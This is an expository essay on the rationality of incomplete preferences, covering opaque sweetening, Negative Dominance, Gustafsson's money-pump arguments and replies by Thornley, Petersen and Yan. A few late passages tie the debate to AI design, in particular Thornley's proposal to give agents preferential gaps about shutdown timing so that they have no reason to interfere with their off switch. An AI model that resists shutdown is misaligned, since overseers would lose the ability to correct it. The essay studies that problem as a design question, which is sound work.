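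No one can extend the professor's cycle to a complete transitive ordering, because adding preferences never removes the ones that clash. The job-seeker is more like someone who has no opinion on whether it rained in Lima yesterday and whose other beliefs are consistent with either answer. She can fill the gap in her preferences consistently, but she can do so in conflicting ways, and nothing she cares about favours one of them. This is a reply to a critic who says she ought to fill the gap because she can do so consistently.

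### Opaque sweetening

Gaps are harder to defend once there is risk. Hare (2010) raised a puzzle in *Take the sugar* that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. In the job-seeker's version, a fair coin has decided which of two closed boxes holds the contract for job A and which holds the contract for job B. Someone then adds a 0.3-point bonus to the contract in the right-hand box.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
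|---|---|---|
| Heads | Job A | Job B with the bonus |
| Tails | Job B | Job A with the bonus |

She doesn't know how the coin landed. Must she take the right box?

One argument that she must prefer the right box uses an imaginary third box, which holds job A with the bonus after heads and job B with the bonus after tails. The third box is better than the left box however the coin landed. The right box offers the same contracts as the third box with the same chances, so she should like those two equally. She should therefore prefer the right box to the left.

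There is also an argument that she may take either. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between job A and job B with the bonus, and she has no preference between those. The same holds if it landed tails. She already knows that if she opened both boxes she would not prefer what was in the right-hand one, so it is odd to insist that she prefer it while they are closed.

Hare offers two ways of extending decision theory, one for each answer. The first uses the same weight whichever way the coin landed. The left box then averages 6 and the right box 6.3 at every weight, so she must take the right box. The second, permissive theory lets the weight vary with the coin. With a weight of 0.6 if the coin landed heads and 0.4 if it landed tails, the left box averages 6.4 and the right box 5.9, so she may take the left box.

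Lederman shows that the permissive theory goes wrong even where there is no gap. It lets Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks, turn down a coin flip that wins her a hundred matchsticks or loses her one. Suppose for simplicity that she accepts almost any weighting of the two goods. She could then give matchsticks a weight of a thousandth if she wins and almost full weight if she loses, and the flip would have a negative expected value. This is a strong reason to reject the theory. A defender of gaps does better to say that the job-seeker must take the right box, even though she knows she wouldn't prefer its contents.

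### Independence against Negative Dominance

In the box case, at least one possible prize in the right box is preferable to one in the left, since job A with the bonus is better than job A alone. But these two prizes never occur on the same result of the coin. In some other lotteries, no possible prize from one option is preferable to any from the other.

A third job, C, scores 5.9 on both income and free time, so it scores 5.9 overall at every weight. Job A scores 5.6 at one end of the job-seeker's range of weights and 6.4 at the other, so she has a gap between jobs A and C. She has a gap between jobs B and C for the same reason. But a coin flip between jobs A and B averages exactly 6 at every weight. By the rule that uses every utility function in the set, she therefore strictly prefers the flip to job C, although she prefers neither job A nor job B to job C.

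This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, a person who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. For people with complete preferences, the principle is close to a truism, because if every prize of one lottery is at least as good as every prize of another, the second lottery can't be better. When preferences are incomplete, the principle conflicts with Independence, and the proof does not assume that the person has a set of utility functions.

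Mira's case illustrates the proof. Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. She has a gap between (4, −2) and what she has now, (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). She is neutral about risk, and an extra marble or matchstick matters as much to her however many she has. Consider two lotteries on a fair four-sided die:

| Roll | First lottery | Improved lottery |
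|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Two | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| Three | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Four | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for four marbles.
2. The first lottery is an even mixture of those two gambles, so by Independence she is indifferent between it and (0, 0).
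3. The improved lottery adds four marbles to one losing prize and four matchsticks to the other. She therefore prefers it to (0, 0).
4. Rolls two and three both bring four marbles, and an even chance of those prizes is worth (−2, 4) to her. Rolls one and four both bring four matchsticks, and an even chance of those is worth (4, −2).
5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved lottery and a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She therefore prefers that flip to (0, 0), though she prefers neither of its prizes.

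Lederman proves versions of the result that allow for diminishing returns and risk aversion, so it does not depend on Mira's steady tastes or her neutrality about risk. It does require two options that are each unranked against a third, and a compromise between them that is ranked against that third option. Jobs A and B meet this condition, because a job halfway between them would score 6 on both income and free time and would beat job C. Lederman argues that preference gaps will usually meet it if a person treats the two considerations symmetrically.

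A defender of gaps in such cases has to give up one of the two principles. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence. On this theory, Mira values a lottery at its average when she can rank all its prizes against one another, so she can refuse the flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), and she still prefers the sweetened box. But although she would be indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the two gambles in step 1, she would not be indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of playing one or the other. Aversion to risk, the usual justification for violating Independence, doesn't seem to explain this. The theory also rules out representing her preferences by a set of expected utilities, because any such representation implies Independence. Gustafsson also gives a money pump against people who violate Independence.

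Giving up Negative Dominance keeps the set of utilities, but then the job-seeker prefers the flip to job C without preferring either of its prizes to job C. Lederman thinks this needs explaining and considers a rule of Isaac Levi's that might explain it. On this rule, a person may choose an option only if it is best on at least one of the ways of valuing options that she accepts. Job C meets this condition against job A alone and against job B alone, but not when all three are on offer, because one of the other two always scores at least 6. Lederman finds it implausible that an option could be acceptable against each rival but not against both together. This seems less strange in the job-seeker's case, since job A beats job C at the weights where job B doesn't, and job B beats it where job A doesn't. She seems to lose less by giving up Negative Dominance than by giving up the other principle.

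Someone who thinks hard choices are vague has another explanation. It may be definite that the flip is better than job C, but indefinite whether job A is better than job C, and likewise for job B. Her preferences could then match what is definitely better. A believer in parity can't give this explanation, because on that view it is definite that neither job A nor job B is better than job C.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related result to argue against any incomparability in value. They replace Independence with a weak principle about people, that a lottery is better if it gives some individuals an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Suppose a coin decides which of two people gains four units of well-being and which loses two. Both have better prospects than if nothing changed. But if we can't weigh one person's gain against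 the other's loss, neither outcome is better than no change, and Negative Dominance implies that the lottery isn't better either. It is easier to see why someone would reject Negative Dominance here, because each person has an interest in the lottery. Lederman points out that abstract considerations such as income and free time have no such interests. The argument is about value, so the job-seeker could accept that one job must be at least as good as the other and still not prefer either. She would then face the conflict between Independence and Negative Dominance in her own preferences.

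## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

The best-known argument against the job-seeker's preferences doesn't involve lotteries. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that anyone with a preferential gap could face a series of offers in which correct reasoning from her preferences leads her to pay for something she could have kept for free. The book's other arguments depend on this one. Its pump for completeness assumes none of the other standard axioms, but its pump for transitivity assumes completeness, and its pump for Independence assumes both. Someone who keeps her gaps by giving up Independence, as in Lederman's theory, can therefore ignore the pump for Independence unless the pump for completeness works.

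### A pump for someone who looks ahead

People often lose money because somebody else knows more than they do, and that need not make them irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole series of offers in advance. But someone who knows the series can look ahead, usually by backward induction. She works out what she would choose at the last offer, uses that to predict the outcome of each choice at the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

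Looking ahead protects the professor with circular preferences from a simple scheme. Suppose the dean charges only for the third switch, from the associate professorship back to the full one. The professor can foresee that he would pay, so accepting the associate professorship would leave him with the full professorship less 20 dollars. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he stops there after one switch and pays nothing.

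The dean can get round this by reversing the order and asking for the money first:

1. Pay 20 dollars to keep the full professorship.
2. If he refuses, take the associate professorship.
3. If he refuses again, take the assistant professorship.

If the professor refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship without paying anything. But at the third offer he would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full one. He foresees this, so he would take the associate professorship at the second offer. He foresees that too, so he pays 20 dollars at the first offer, because he would rather have the full professorship less 20 dollars than the associate one. This pump is forcing because his preferences require him to pay, and it works because he looks ahead.

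A money pump is harder to build against someone with incomplete preferences, because when she is offered the crucial trade, between options she cannot rank, she has no preference that requires her to accept or refuse it.

### The single-souring pump

The simplest pump against a gap has two steps. The job-seeker holds the contract for job A. At the first step she can keep it or give it up. If she gives it up, she must then choose between job B and A−, which is job A with the 0.3-point charge. She knows all this from the start.

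At the second step she has a gap between A− and job B, so it isn't irrational for her to take either one. She therefore can't use backward induction to predict which she will take. Since she might take job B, and she doesn't prefer job A to it, moving on at the first step doesn't seem irrational. But if neither moving on nor then taking A− is irrational, she can do both and end up with A− when she could have kept A.

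Someone indifferent between the two jobs would not have this problem. Any charge would make her prefer job B, so she would take job B at the second step and never pay.

The single-souring pump is non-forcing because, although no step is forbidden, the job-seeker can also keep job A at the first step or take job B at the second. Gustafsson considers such pumps implausible as exploitation schemes. If the careers adviser set one up to collect the charge, he might end up only exchanging job B for job A, which need not benefit him or harm her. His prospects would improve if he could also steer her second choice, but the pump itself does not give him that power. A further requirement of rationality, compatible with all her preferences, might also rule out one of the steps.

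### How the precaution principle follows

A poor scheme for the adviser can still be a problem for the job-seeker, because if she takes both steps she has paid for something she could have kept. Gustafsson thinks that she must have gone wrong somewhere, and he derives a rule of caution from four premises:

1. **The losing sequence is irrational.** If she knows what lies ahead, gives up A and then takes A−, her two choices together violate a requirement of rationality.
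2. **Rational decomposition.** If a sequence of choices is irrational and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. **Decision-tree separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options she can still reach, and not on those she has already given up.
4. **Future-choice independence.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what she expects to choose.

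Suppose that her beliefs and preferences, including the gap, are not irrational, and that she gives up A and then takes A−. By the first two premises, at least one of these choices is irrational. By separability it can't be the second, because at that point she can reach only A− and job B, and she prefers neither. So the irrational choice is the first. Now suppose that she gives up A and then takes job B. By the fourth premise, her first choice is no more rational than it would have been if she had gone on to take A−, so it is irrational in this case too. (This assumes that a different choice at the second step would not have changed her earlier beliefs and preferences.)

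Gustafsson calls the resulting principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, or the precaution principle for short. Under this principle, a person must keep an option if giving it up would lead to a choice between a souring of that option and something she does not prefer to the souring.

Gustafsson defends decomposition on the grounds that people make choices at particular moments. If rationality forbade a sequence but none of the choices in it, the job-seeker could meet every requirement that applied to her at each moment and still complete the sequence, so the prohibition would never guide her away from the loss. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample in which a person is undecided between several complete rankings, but Gustafsson replies that it doesn't solve this problem of guidance.

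Separability is easiest to see in terms of sunk costs. Once the job-seeker has given up job A, she can't get it back, so Gustafsson thinks it should no longer affect her choice. One might try to avoid this by forward induction, which assumes that one's own past choices were rational. She would then have to take job B at the second step, since taking A− would make the first step a mistake. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't explain why she should care, at the second step, whether the first was rational. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. Gustafsson answered that even if the job-seeker remembers job A perfectly, it gives her no reason at the second step to rule out A−, because job B is not better than A−.

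She also seems able to regret only the first step. If she ends up with A−, she can regret giving up job A but not turning down job B, because she doesn't prefer B to A−.

The fourth premise is less obvious than it looks, and Gustafsson once rejected it. In 2016 he argued that taking A− at the second step makes the first step irrational, though the first step would have been permissible if she had then taken job B. He now finds it implausible that the rationality of a choice could depend on later events.

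Under the precaution principle, the job-seeker may take job B in a direct choice between jobs A and B. Oddly, she may not give up A for a choice between B and A−, even though she could then take B. She must keep A even if she always settles choices between jobs she cannot rank by taking the one with the shorter commute, B has the shorter commute, and she is certain she will follow this rule.

Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling. He replies that none of the premises mentions what she expects to choose, so they are as plausible when she is certain as when she isn't. He suspects that people who are puzzled think it would be irrational for her to depart from her rule at the second step, which contradicts separability. But the case also gives some reason to doubt the first premise. If she gave up job A with good reason to expect that she would take job B, and then surprised herself by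 taking A−, one could say that she had made a wrong prediction rather than an irrational sequence of choices.

He also offers what he calls a slightly less conclusive argument for a more general rule, precautionary backward induction. An outcome is "rationally allowed" if she could reach it by later choices that are not irrational. Giving up job A has two such outcomes, A− and job B. A− is worse than job A and neither outcome is better, so giving up job A has a possible downside and no possible upside. A sensible person treats outside risks, such as bad weather, this way. It is less clear that she should treat her own later choice the same way, since it is up to her. Gustafsson would answer that, although the choice is up to her, nothing in her preferences will count against A− when she makes it.

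### A souring on each side

A job-seeker who follows the precaution principle avoids the single-souring pump by keeping job A, but the principle does not protect her from the dual-souring pump, which Peter Hammond described in 1988. At the first step she chooses between two routes. One leads to a choice between A− and job B. The other leads to a choice between job A and B−, which is job B with a 0.3-point charge.

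Whichever route she takes, she may end up paying for a job she could have had for free on the other route. Caution doesn't help her choose, because each route includes an outcome that is worse than an outcome on the other route. A− is worse than job A, and B− is worse than job B. But this pump is also non-forcing. She may take job A or job B without a charge, and the person who set up the pump may gain nothing.

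The dual-souring pump requires a gap that survives some souring of either job. The job-seeker's gap survives any charge below 0.8 points on either job. To cover other people, Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. He reasons that a gap involves some perplexity about how the two options compare, and that this perplexity should be the same from both sides.

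### The precaution pump

Gustafsson's main argument is that a person can be exploited because she follows the precaution principle. The job-seeker again holds the contract for job A. She will receive up to four offers, and the series ends as soon as she accepts one. A−− is job A with two charges of 0.3 points, or 0.6 in all.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
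| First | A− | She gets the second offer | Accept |
| Second | A−− | She gets the third offer | Either |
| Third | Job B | She gets the fourth offer | Accept |
| Fourth | B− | She keeps job A | Either |

She can keep job A for free by refusing all four offers. To see why she doesn't, we start with the last one.

In the **fourth offer**, she chooses between B− and job A. B− scores higher at a weight of 0.4 (6.1 to 5.6), but job A scores higher at 0.6 (6.4 to 5.3). She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.

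At the **third offer**, she can take job B, or refuse it and then choose between job A and B−, a souring of job B. She doesn't prefer job A to B−, so the precaution principle requires her to take job B.

At the second offer, she knows that if she refuses, she will take job B at the next one, so she is in effect choosing between A−− and job B. Job B scores higher at a weight of 0.4 (6.4 to 5), and A−− scores higher at 0.6 (5.8 to 5.6). She again has a gap between the two, so neither choice is irrational.

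**First offer.** She can take A−, or refuse and effectively face a choice between A−− and job B. A−− is a souring of A−, and she doesn't prefer job B to A−. By the precaution principle, she must take A−.

She therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with job A and a charge of 0.3 points. The pump is forcing because the precaution principle settles the only choice she actually faces. The optional choices would come later, and she accepts the charge to avoid them.

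No single weight in her range would lead her to do this. Someone with a fixed weight of 0.6 would keep job A at the fourth offer, so she would refuse every earlier offer. Someone with a fixed weight of 0.4 would take B− at the fourth offer, but she would refuse the first two offers and take job B at the third. Someone with any fixed weight in between would also end up with job A or job B without a charge. The job-seeker pays because of the gap combined with the precaution principle.

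She might protest that paying is the best she can do, because at the first offer she can't guarantee that she will later refuse the other three. Gustafsson considers this protest on behalf of someone with cyclic preferences. He answers that he is criticising the preferences, because they put the free option out of reach, and that the choice at the first offer may be perfectly rational given those preferences. This answer is convincing for the professor, whose preferences would require him to give up the full professorship at the third offer. It is less convincing for the job-seeker, who loses job A only because she might give it up at the fourth offer, though nothing would require her to.

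### Trusting oneself after a mistake

Backward induction assumes that a person would act rationally, and would keep trusting herself to do so, even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. If refusing the first offer is irrational, it is unclear why the job-seeker should assume that she would be rational at the fourth. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) try to avoid this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

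The problem doesn't arise when every choice that backward induction prescribes would end the series, as in the dean's second scheme. The precaution pump doesn't meet this condition, because she may refuse the second offer and continue to the third. Gustafsson therefore gives an indirect proof, which assumes only that she stays rational, and keeps trusting herself, at offers she can reach without having made an irrational choice.

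1. Suppose she can reach all four offers in this way. At the third, she knows that she might take either option at the fourth, so caution requires her to take job B. Refusing would be irrational, which means that she can't reach the fourth offer without irrationality after all.
2. Suppose she can reach the first three. She would take job B at the third, so the second is in effect a choice between A−− and job B. Caution then requires her to accept the first offer, so she can't reach the second without irrationality.
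3. Suppose she can reach only the first two. Refusing the second offer would then be irrational, so she would accept A−−. But she prefers A− to A−−, so she must accept the first offer, and again she can't reach the second without irrationality.

All three suppositions fail, so refusing the first offer is irrational. The proof removes the worry about backward induction, but its first two steps rely on the precaution principle, so it doesn't help anyone who doubts that principle.

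### Larger losses

Someone who keeps her options unranked can lose more than 0.3 points. Gustafsson notes that the pump can be extended backwards into a long series of rounds, in which she starts by paying a large sum to avoid all the later rounds. This works if small changes in her wealth don't alter her preferences between the options.

The job-seeker's preferences meet this condition, because an equal charge on both jobs leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. In the last round she would accept A−, which is job A with a charge of 0.3 points. In the round before it, continuing is therefore worth the same to her as A−. If the charges on all the other contracts rise by 0.3 points, the same reasoning leads her to accept job A with a charge of 0.6. A third round brings the charge to 0.9, which exceeds the threshold of 0.8, so she would strictly prefer job B, which she could have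 had without a charge in the last round. With enough rounds, she ends up with something she likes less than either original job.

### What the argument assumes

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. It argues against the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy axioms such as Completeness. Philosophers usually claim instead that rationality requires agents to satisfy these axioms, but that claim also depends on substantive assumptions. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists the assumptions behind the precaution pump, and the table states them in plain words.

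| Assumption | In plain words | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one option | No, Gustafsson stipulates it |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If it survives a souring of one option, it survives a souring of the other | Slightly |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could face these four offers | Slightly |
| Limited backward induction | She predicts her choices at offers she can reach without irrationality | Slightly |
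| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for what one knew one could keep for free | Yes |
| Irrationality of single sourings | Giving up A and then taking A− is irrational as a sequence | Yes |
| Rational decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, unless the beliefs or preferences are irrational | Yes |
| Future-choice independence | What she later does can't change whether her present choice is rational | Yes |
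| Decision-tree separability | Options already given up don't matter | Yes, most of all |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that would force an otherwise rational person into such a loss are irrational | Yes |

A defender of gaps gives up very little by accepting the stipulation about souring, since it only reclassifies some gaps as indifference, which nobody in this debate thinks irrational. Symmetry may fail for unusual pairs, such as existing and never having existed. Someone who can't compare the two may have a gap between them, and it's hard to see what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. Gustafsson replies that such cases are irrelevant if expected utility theory covers only outcomes that a person could face in some decision.

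The last assumption in the table lets us infer a fault in the person's attitudes from a possible loss. The job-seeker may never receive these four offers, and if she doesn't, her gap will never cause this loss. Gustafsson claims that her preferences are irrational because of what they would lead her to do if she received the offers.

Gustafsson uses the irrationality of single sourings, decomposition and future-choice independence only to derive the precaution principle. Someone who finds the principle obvious can accept it as a requirement in its own right and drop all three assumptions. This shortens the argument but leaves out the reasons for the principle, without which it is hard to say why someone who can simply take job B should pay to avoid being offered A− alongside it.

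Separability can't be dropped in the same way. The fourth offer is a threat only because the job-seeker can rationally take B− after turning down job B. If it were irrational to take something worse than an offer she had already refused, she would have to keep job A at that point. She could then foresee this at the earlier offers and refuse A− at the first. Gustafsson accepts that the pump depends on separability and describes his case for completeness as the pump plus a separate defence of separability.

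## Replies to the money pumps: remember what you turned down, or accept the loss

The precaution pump works only if the job-seeker is permitted to take B− at the fourth offer after turning down job B. The most direct reply is that she isn't, because she should never settle for something worse than an offer she has refused.

### A rule that looks back

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends this rule in a comment on John Wentworth and David Lorell's essay *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Sami Petersen develops a more general version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Both were writing about artificial agents, though the rules apply to people in the same way. Thornley has proposed building agents with preferential gaps between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, so that they have no reason to interfere with their off switch. Wentworth and Lorell objected that such gaps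 lead an agent into needless losses.

If the job-seeker gives up job A in the single-souring pump, Thornley's rule forbids her to take A− afterwards, so she takes job B. She foresees this at the first step, so she is choosing there between job A and job B. She may take either, and neither choice leaves her with A−.

The precaution pump takes longer to work through. The table starts with the last offer.

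| Offer | Already turned down | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B−, or keep job A | A−, A−− and job B | Keep job A, since B− is worse than job B |
| Third: job B, or go on | A− and A−− | Either, since going on now means keeping job A |
| Second: A−−, or go on | A− | Go on, since A−− is worse than A− |
| First: A−, or go on | Nothing | Go on, for a different reason |

At the first offer she has turned nothing down, so a rule about the past does not apply. But she can now foresee that refusing leads to job A or job B. Job A is better than A−, and job B is not worse. Refusing A− might therefore get her a better job and cannot get her a worse one, so the same caution that made her pay in Gustafsson's version now makes her refuse. Thornley's wider principle, the Caprice Rule, also covers this step directly. Under this rule, she must not carry out a sequence of trades if another available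 sequence ends in something that scores at least as high at every one of her weights and higher at one or more. She may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

Petersen's rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for one-off choices from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley denies that rationality requires complete preferences. Under Strong Maximality, a person first strikes out every option that she ranks below another. She then strikes out any remaining option if she is indifferent between it and one already struck out. The second step makes no difference if her preferences are transitive, as the job-seeker's are.

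Petersen applies this to whole plans and calls the result dynamic strong maximality. At each point, the agent picks any plan that is still open and acceptable and was not worse than another plan available earlier. The precaution pump offers five plans, which end in A−, A−−, job B, B− and job A. At the start, the job-seeker rules out A− and A−− because they are worse than job A, and B− because it is worse than job B. If she reaches the fourth offer, only job A and B− are left. Neither is worse than the other, but B− was worse than job B when job B was still available, so she keeps job A.

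Petersen reaches the same result as Thornley and also proves that it holds generally. An agent who follows the rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have followed, however long the series of choices. The proofs cover chance events and require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so the preferences need not be transitive.

The rule also never makes the job-seeker choose against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she knew which choices she would face. Suppose the rule stopped her from taking A− when the only alternative was something she liked even less. Then everything she could reach by giving up job A would have been worse than job A, so she would not have given it up.

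### Sunk costs and resolute choice

Gustafsson replies that job B is a sunk cost by the time the job-seeker reaches the fourth offer. He makes this point in *Money-Pump Arguments* as part of a longer argument against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even though one would choose differently if one had never adopted it. He distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

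| Approach | What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She follows it even if she prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
| Revision | She comes to prefer following it | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the old ones still look irrational |
| Constraint | She becomes unable to depart from it | People who have made a plan can still abandon it |
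| Second-order | She has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs among her ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | She cares whether an outcome comes from sticking to the plan | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it |
| Conservative | She follows it unless she prefers to depart from it | Without such a preference, departing still isn't irrational |

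The fine-grained approach is the most tempting of the first five. The job-seeker could say that getting A− when she might have had job A is a different outcome from just getting A−, and that she likes it less. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide up outcomes however they like, no pattern of choice counts as irrational, because anyone can redescribe the outcomes to remove the problem. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. He thinks that can't be rational here, because the lost chance of job A is a sunk cost.

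The conservative approach is the closest to Thornley's and Petersen's rules. It doesn't help the professor with circular preferences, because if he plans to keep his full professorship, he will prefer to break that plan at the dean's third offer. The job-seeker will never prefer to break her plan. If she plans to keep job A, she can do so at the fourth offer without giving up anything she prefers. Gustafsson accepts that the conservative approach would block the precaution pump if it were a requirement of rationality, but he can't see what would be irrational about taking B− at that point. The job-seeker's only reason for not planning to take B− was that a plan ending in job B was better, and that plan is no longer open.

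The charge of honouring sunk costs is less damaging here than usual. In an example that Yan borrows in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, Hillary finishes a half-built canal because she has paid for the first half, although she wouldn't think it worth finishing if that half were a natural feature. She loses something by attending to the past, whereas the job-seeker doesn't. Yan accepts this difference but argues that it doesn't make attending to the past a rational requirement. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary might let her past spending decide, just as she might flip a coin, but she wouldn't have to. In the same way, the job-seeker may use job B to settle the choice between job A and B−, but rationality can't require her to.

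Whether it is enough for the look-back rule to be permitted, rather than required, depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether an artificial agent will throw away resources needs only a policy that the agent reliably follows, and Petersen's proofs answer that question. Gustafsson asks whether the job-seeker's preferences are irrational. If looking back is only her policy, it still wouldn't be irrational for her to take B− at the fourth offer. Under the precaution principle, that is reason enough to pay at the first, however sure she is that she will stick to the policy. The look-back rule therefore protects her from the loss, but it answers Gustafsson only if she treats it as a requirement of rationality or rejects the precaution principle.

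### Does the rule complete her preferences after all?

Wentworth and Lorell argue instead, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling them. In their example, two friends share a pizza, and each can veto any swap for another topping. The table shows how each friend scores three toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
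| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though those two swaps would have brought them pepperoni.

They could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. This may be a bad deal for one of them if one of the two swaps comes up more often than the other, so they let chance decide whether each gives up his veto. They set the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gap in the ranking. Wentworth and Lorell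 conclude that any system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them. Their argument applies when one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both, which is also the condition for a gap to survive a souring.

Thornley replies that the friends get stuck because their veto rule allows only swaps that both like at the time, not because of the gap in their preferences. Under the Caprice Rule, a pair who could foresee both swaps would make them, since pepperoni scores higher than mushroom for both. A pair who couldn't foresee the second swap would miss out on the pepperoni, but they wouldn't know it, so they would feel no pressure to change.

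If an agent can't think ahead, a designer who can might still fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, each with probability one half. In one, choosing A means missing A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't lower that chance. Filling the gap reduces the chance of a loss only if one situation is more likely than the other.

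Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that this is easy to miss in small decision trees. Thornley then extends the rule to cover this uncertainty by applying it to lotteries. For example, an agent who thinks there is an even chance of a later offer can treat giving up A as a lottery over what it would end up with.

Another commenter suspects that following the rule gradually makes the agent's preferences complete. Once the job-seeker has turned down job A, she will never again take A− if she can have job B, so anyone who watches her from then on will think that she prefers B to A−. As she turns down more options, more of her choices will look like this. Thornley grants that the agent's preferences move towards completeness, but only as it faces a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

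Petersen resists more firmly in a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen. They distinguish between what an agent may, must and does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, equally far away in different directions. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't mean that it had to go that way, or that it now prefers hay to water. Similarly, an agent that knows what lies ahead picks freely among acceptable plans and then carries one out.

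Surprises are harder to handle. Suppose the job-seeker gives up job A expecting to get job B, then finds that A− is also on offer. The extended version of Petersen's rule makes her take job B, although she has no preference between B and A− and could not have planned for this choice. Petersen calls this kind of narrowing "trammelling" and proves limits on it. It occurs only if the surprise brings new outcomes, and even then the agent can choose freely among options that are unranked against each other, as long as no other option is better than any of them. If someone offers the job-seeker job A again, she can still choose either A or B. Her history has ruled out A−, the worse version of job A, without giving her a preference between A and B.

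Petersen also has a stronger result, but it doesn't apply to the agent choosing between jobs A and B. It guarantees at least as many freely choosable options as there are "comparability classes", which are groups of options such that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. This requires that if she can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, then she can compare X with Z. But she can compare a version of job A that carries a 1-point charge with both job A and job B, even though she can't compare job A with job B. The result also fails to apply to anyone who can't rank two options but could if one became bad enough, which covers most ordinary cases of incomplete preferences.

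Wentworth was not persuaded. He says that if the agent settles on a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, all the narrowing has happened at once. Someone who wants a machine to leave its off switch alone cares about its later behaviour. Petersen replies with an example in which an agent chooses first between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both of the things it picks. It must not end up with A and B, because it could have had A+ and B+, which is a better pair. Any other pair is acceptable, including B+ and B. If the agent were instead indifferent between A and B+, it would prefer A to B, because B+ is better than B. It would then also prefer A+ to B, so it would never take B at the second choice. Treating the missing preference as indifference therefore gives a false prediction.

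Wentworth's objection matters to an engineer, but it doesn't show that the job-seeker has acquired a preference. Keeping a promise to have lunch with one friend rather than another doesn't mean you now like that friend more. If the job-seeker turns down A− because of what she refused earlier, she will still be undecided between the same two contracts when she meets them without that history.

### Three principles that can't all be true

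Yan gives up a different part of the argument. For Yan, the person who ends up with A− may have done nothing irrational at all, and the assumption that she must have gone wrong somewhere is the mistake. The case for this starts from three principles that seem plausible on their own:

1. **The Comparative Money Pump Principle.** When no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end in something worse than another available series would have brought, than to make a series without that defect.
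2. **The Sequence-Constituent Principle.** If one series of choices is more rational than another, some of the individual choices in it must be more rational.
3. **The Rationality-Availability Principle.** When only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational to choose than another only if some difference in how they compare favours it.

Yan uses two mirror-image situations to show that they conflict. In the first, the job-seeker chooses between job B and A+, which is job A with a 0.3-point bonus. If she takes job B, she can then swap it for job A without the bonus. In the second, she chooses between job A and B+, which is job B with the same bonus. If she takes job A, she can then swap it for job B without the bonus. In both situations, her second choice is between plain job A and plain job B.

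| First choice | Second choice | If she swaps | If she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes job B over A+ | Job B or job A | Job A, worse than A+ | Job B, not worse than anything she could have had |
| Takes job A over B+ | Job A or job B | Job B, worse than B+ | Job A, not worse than anything she could have had |

By the first principle, staying is more rational than swapping in both situations. Within each situation, her first choice is the same whether she stays or swaps, so by the second principle the difference must lie in the second choice. Choosing job B must therefore be more rational than choosing job A in the top row, and less rational in the bottom row. By the third principle, how the two jobs compare must then favour job B in the top row and job A in the bottom row. The comparison is the same in both rows and can't favour both jobs, so at least one principle is false. The argument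 works whether the two jobs are on a par, incomparable, vaguely ranked, or ranked in a way nobody can see.

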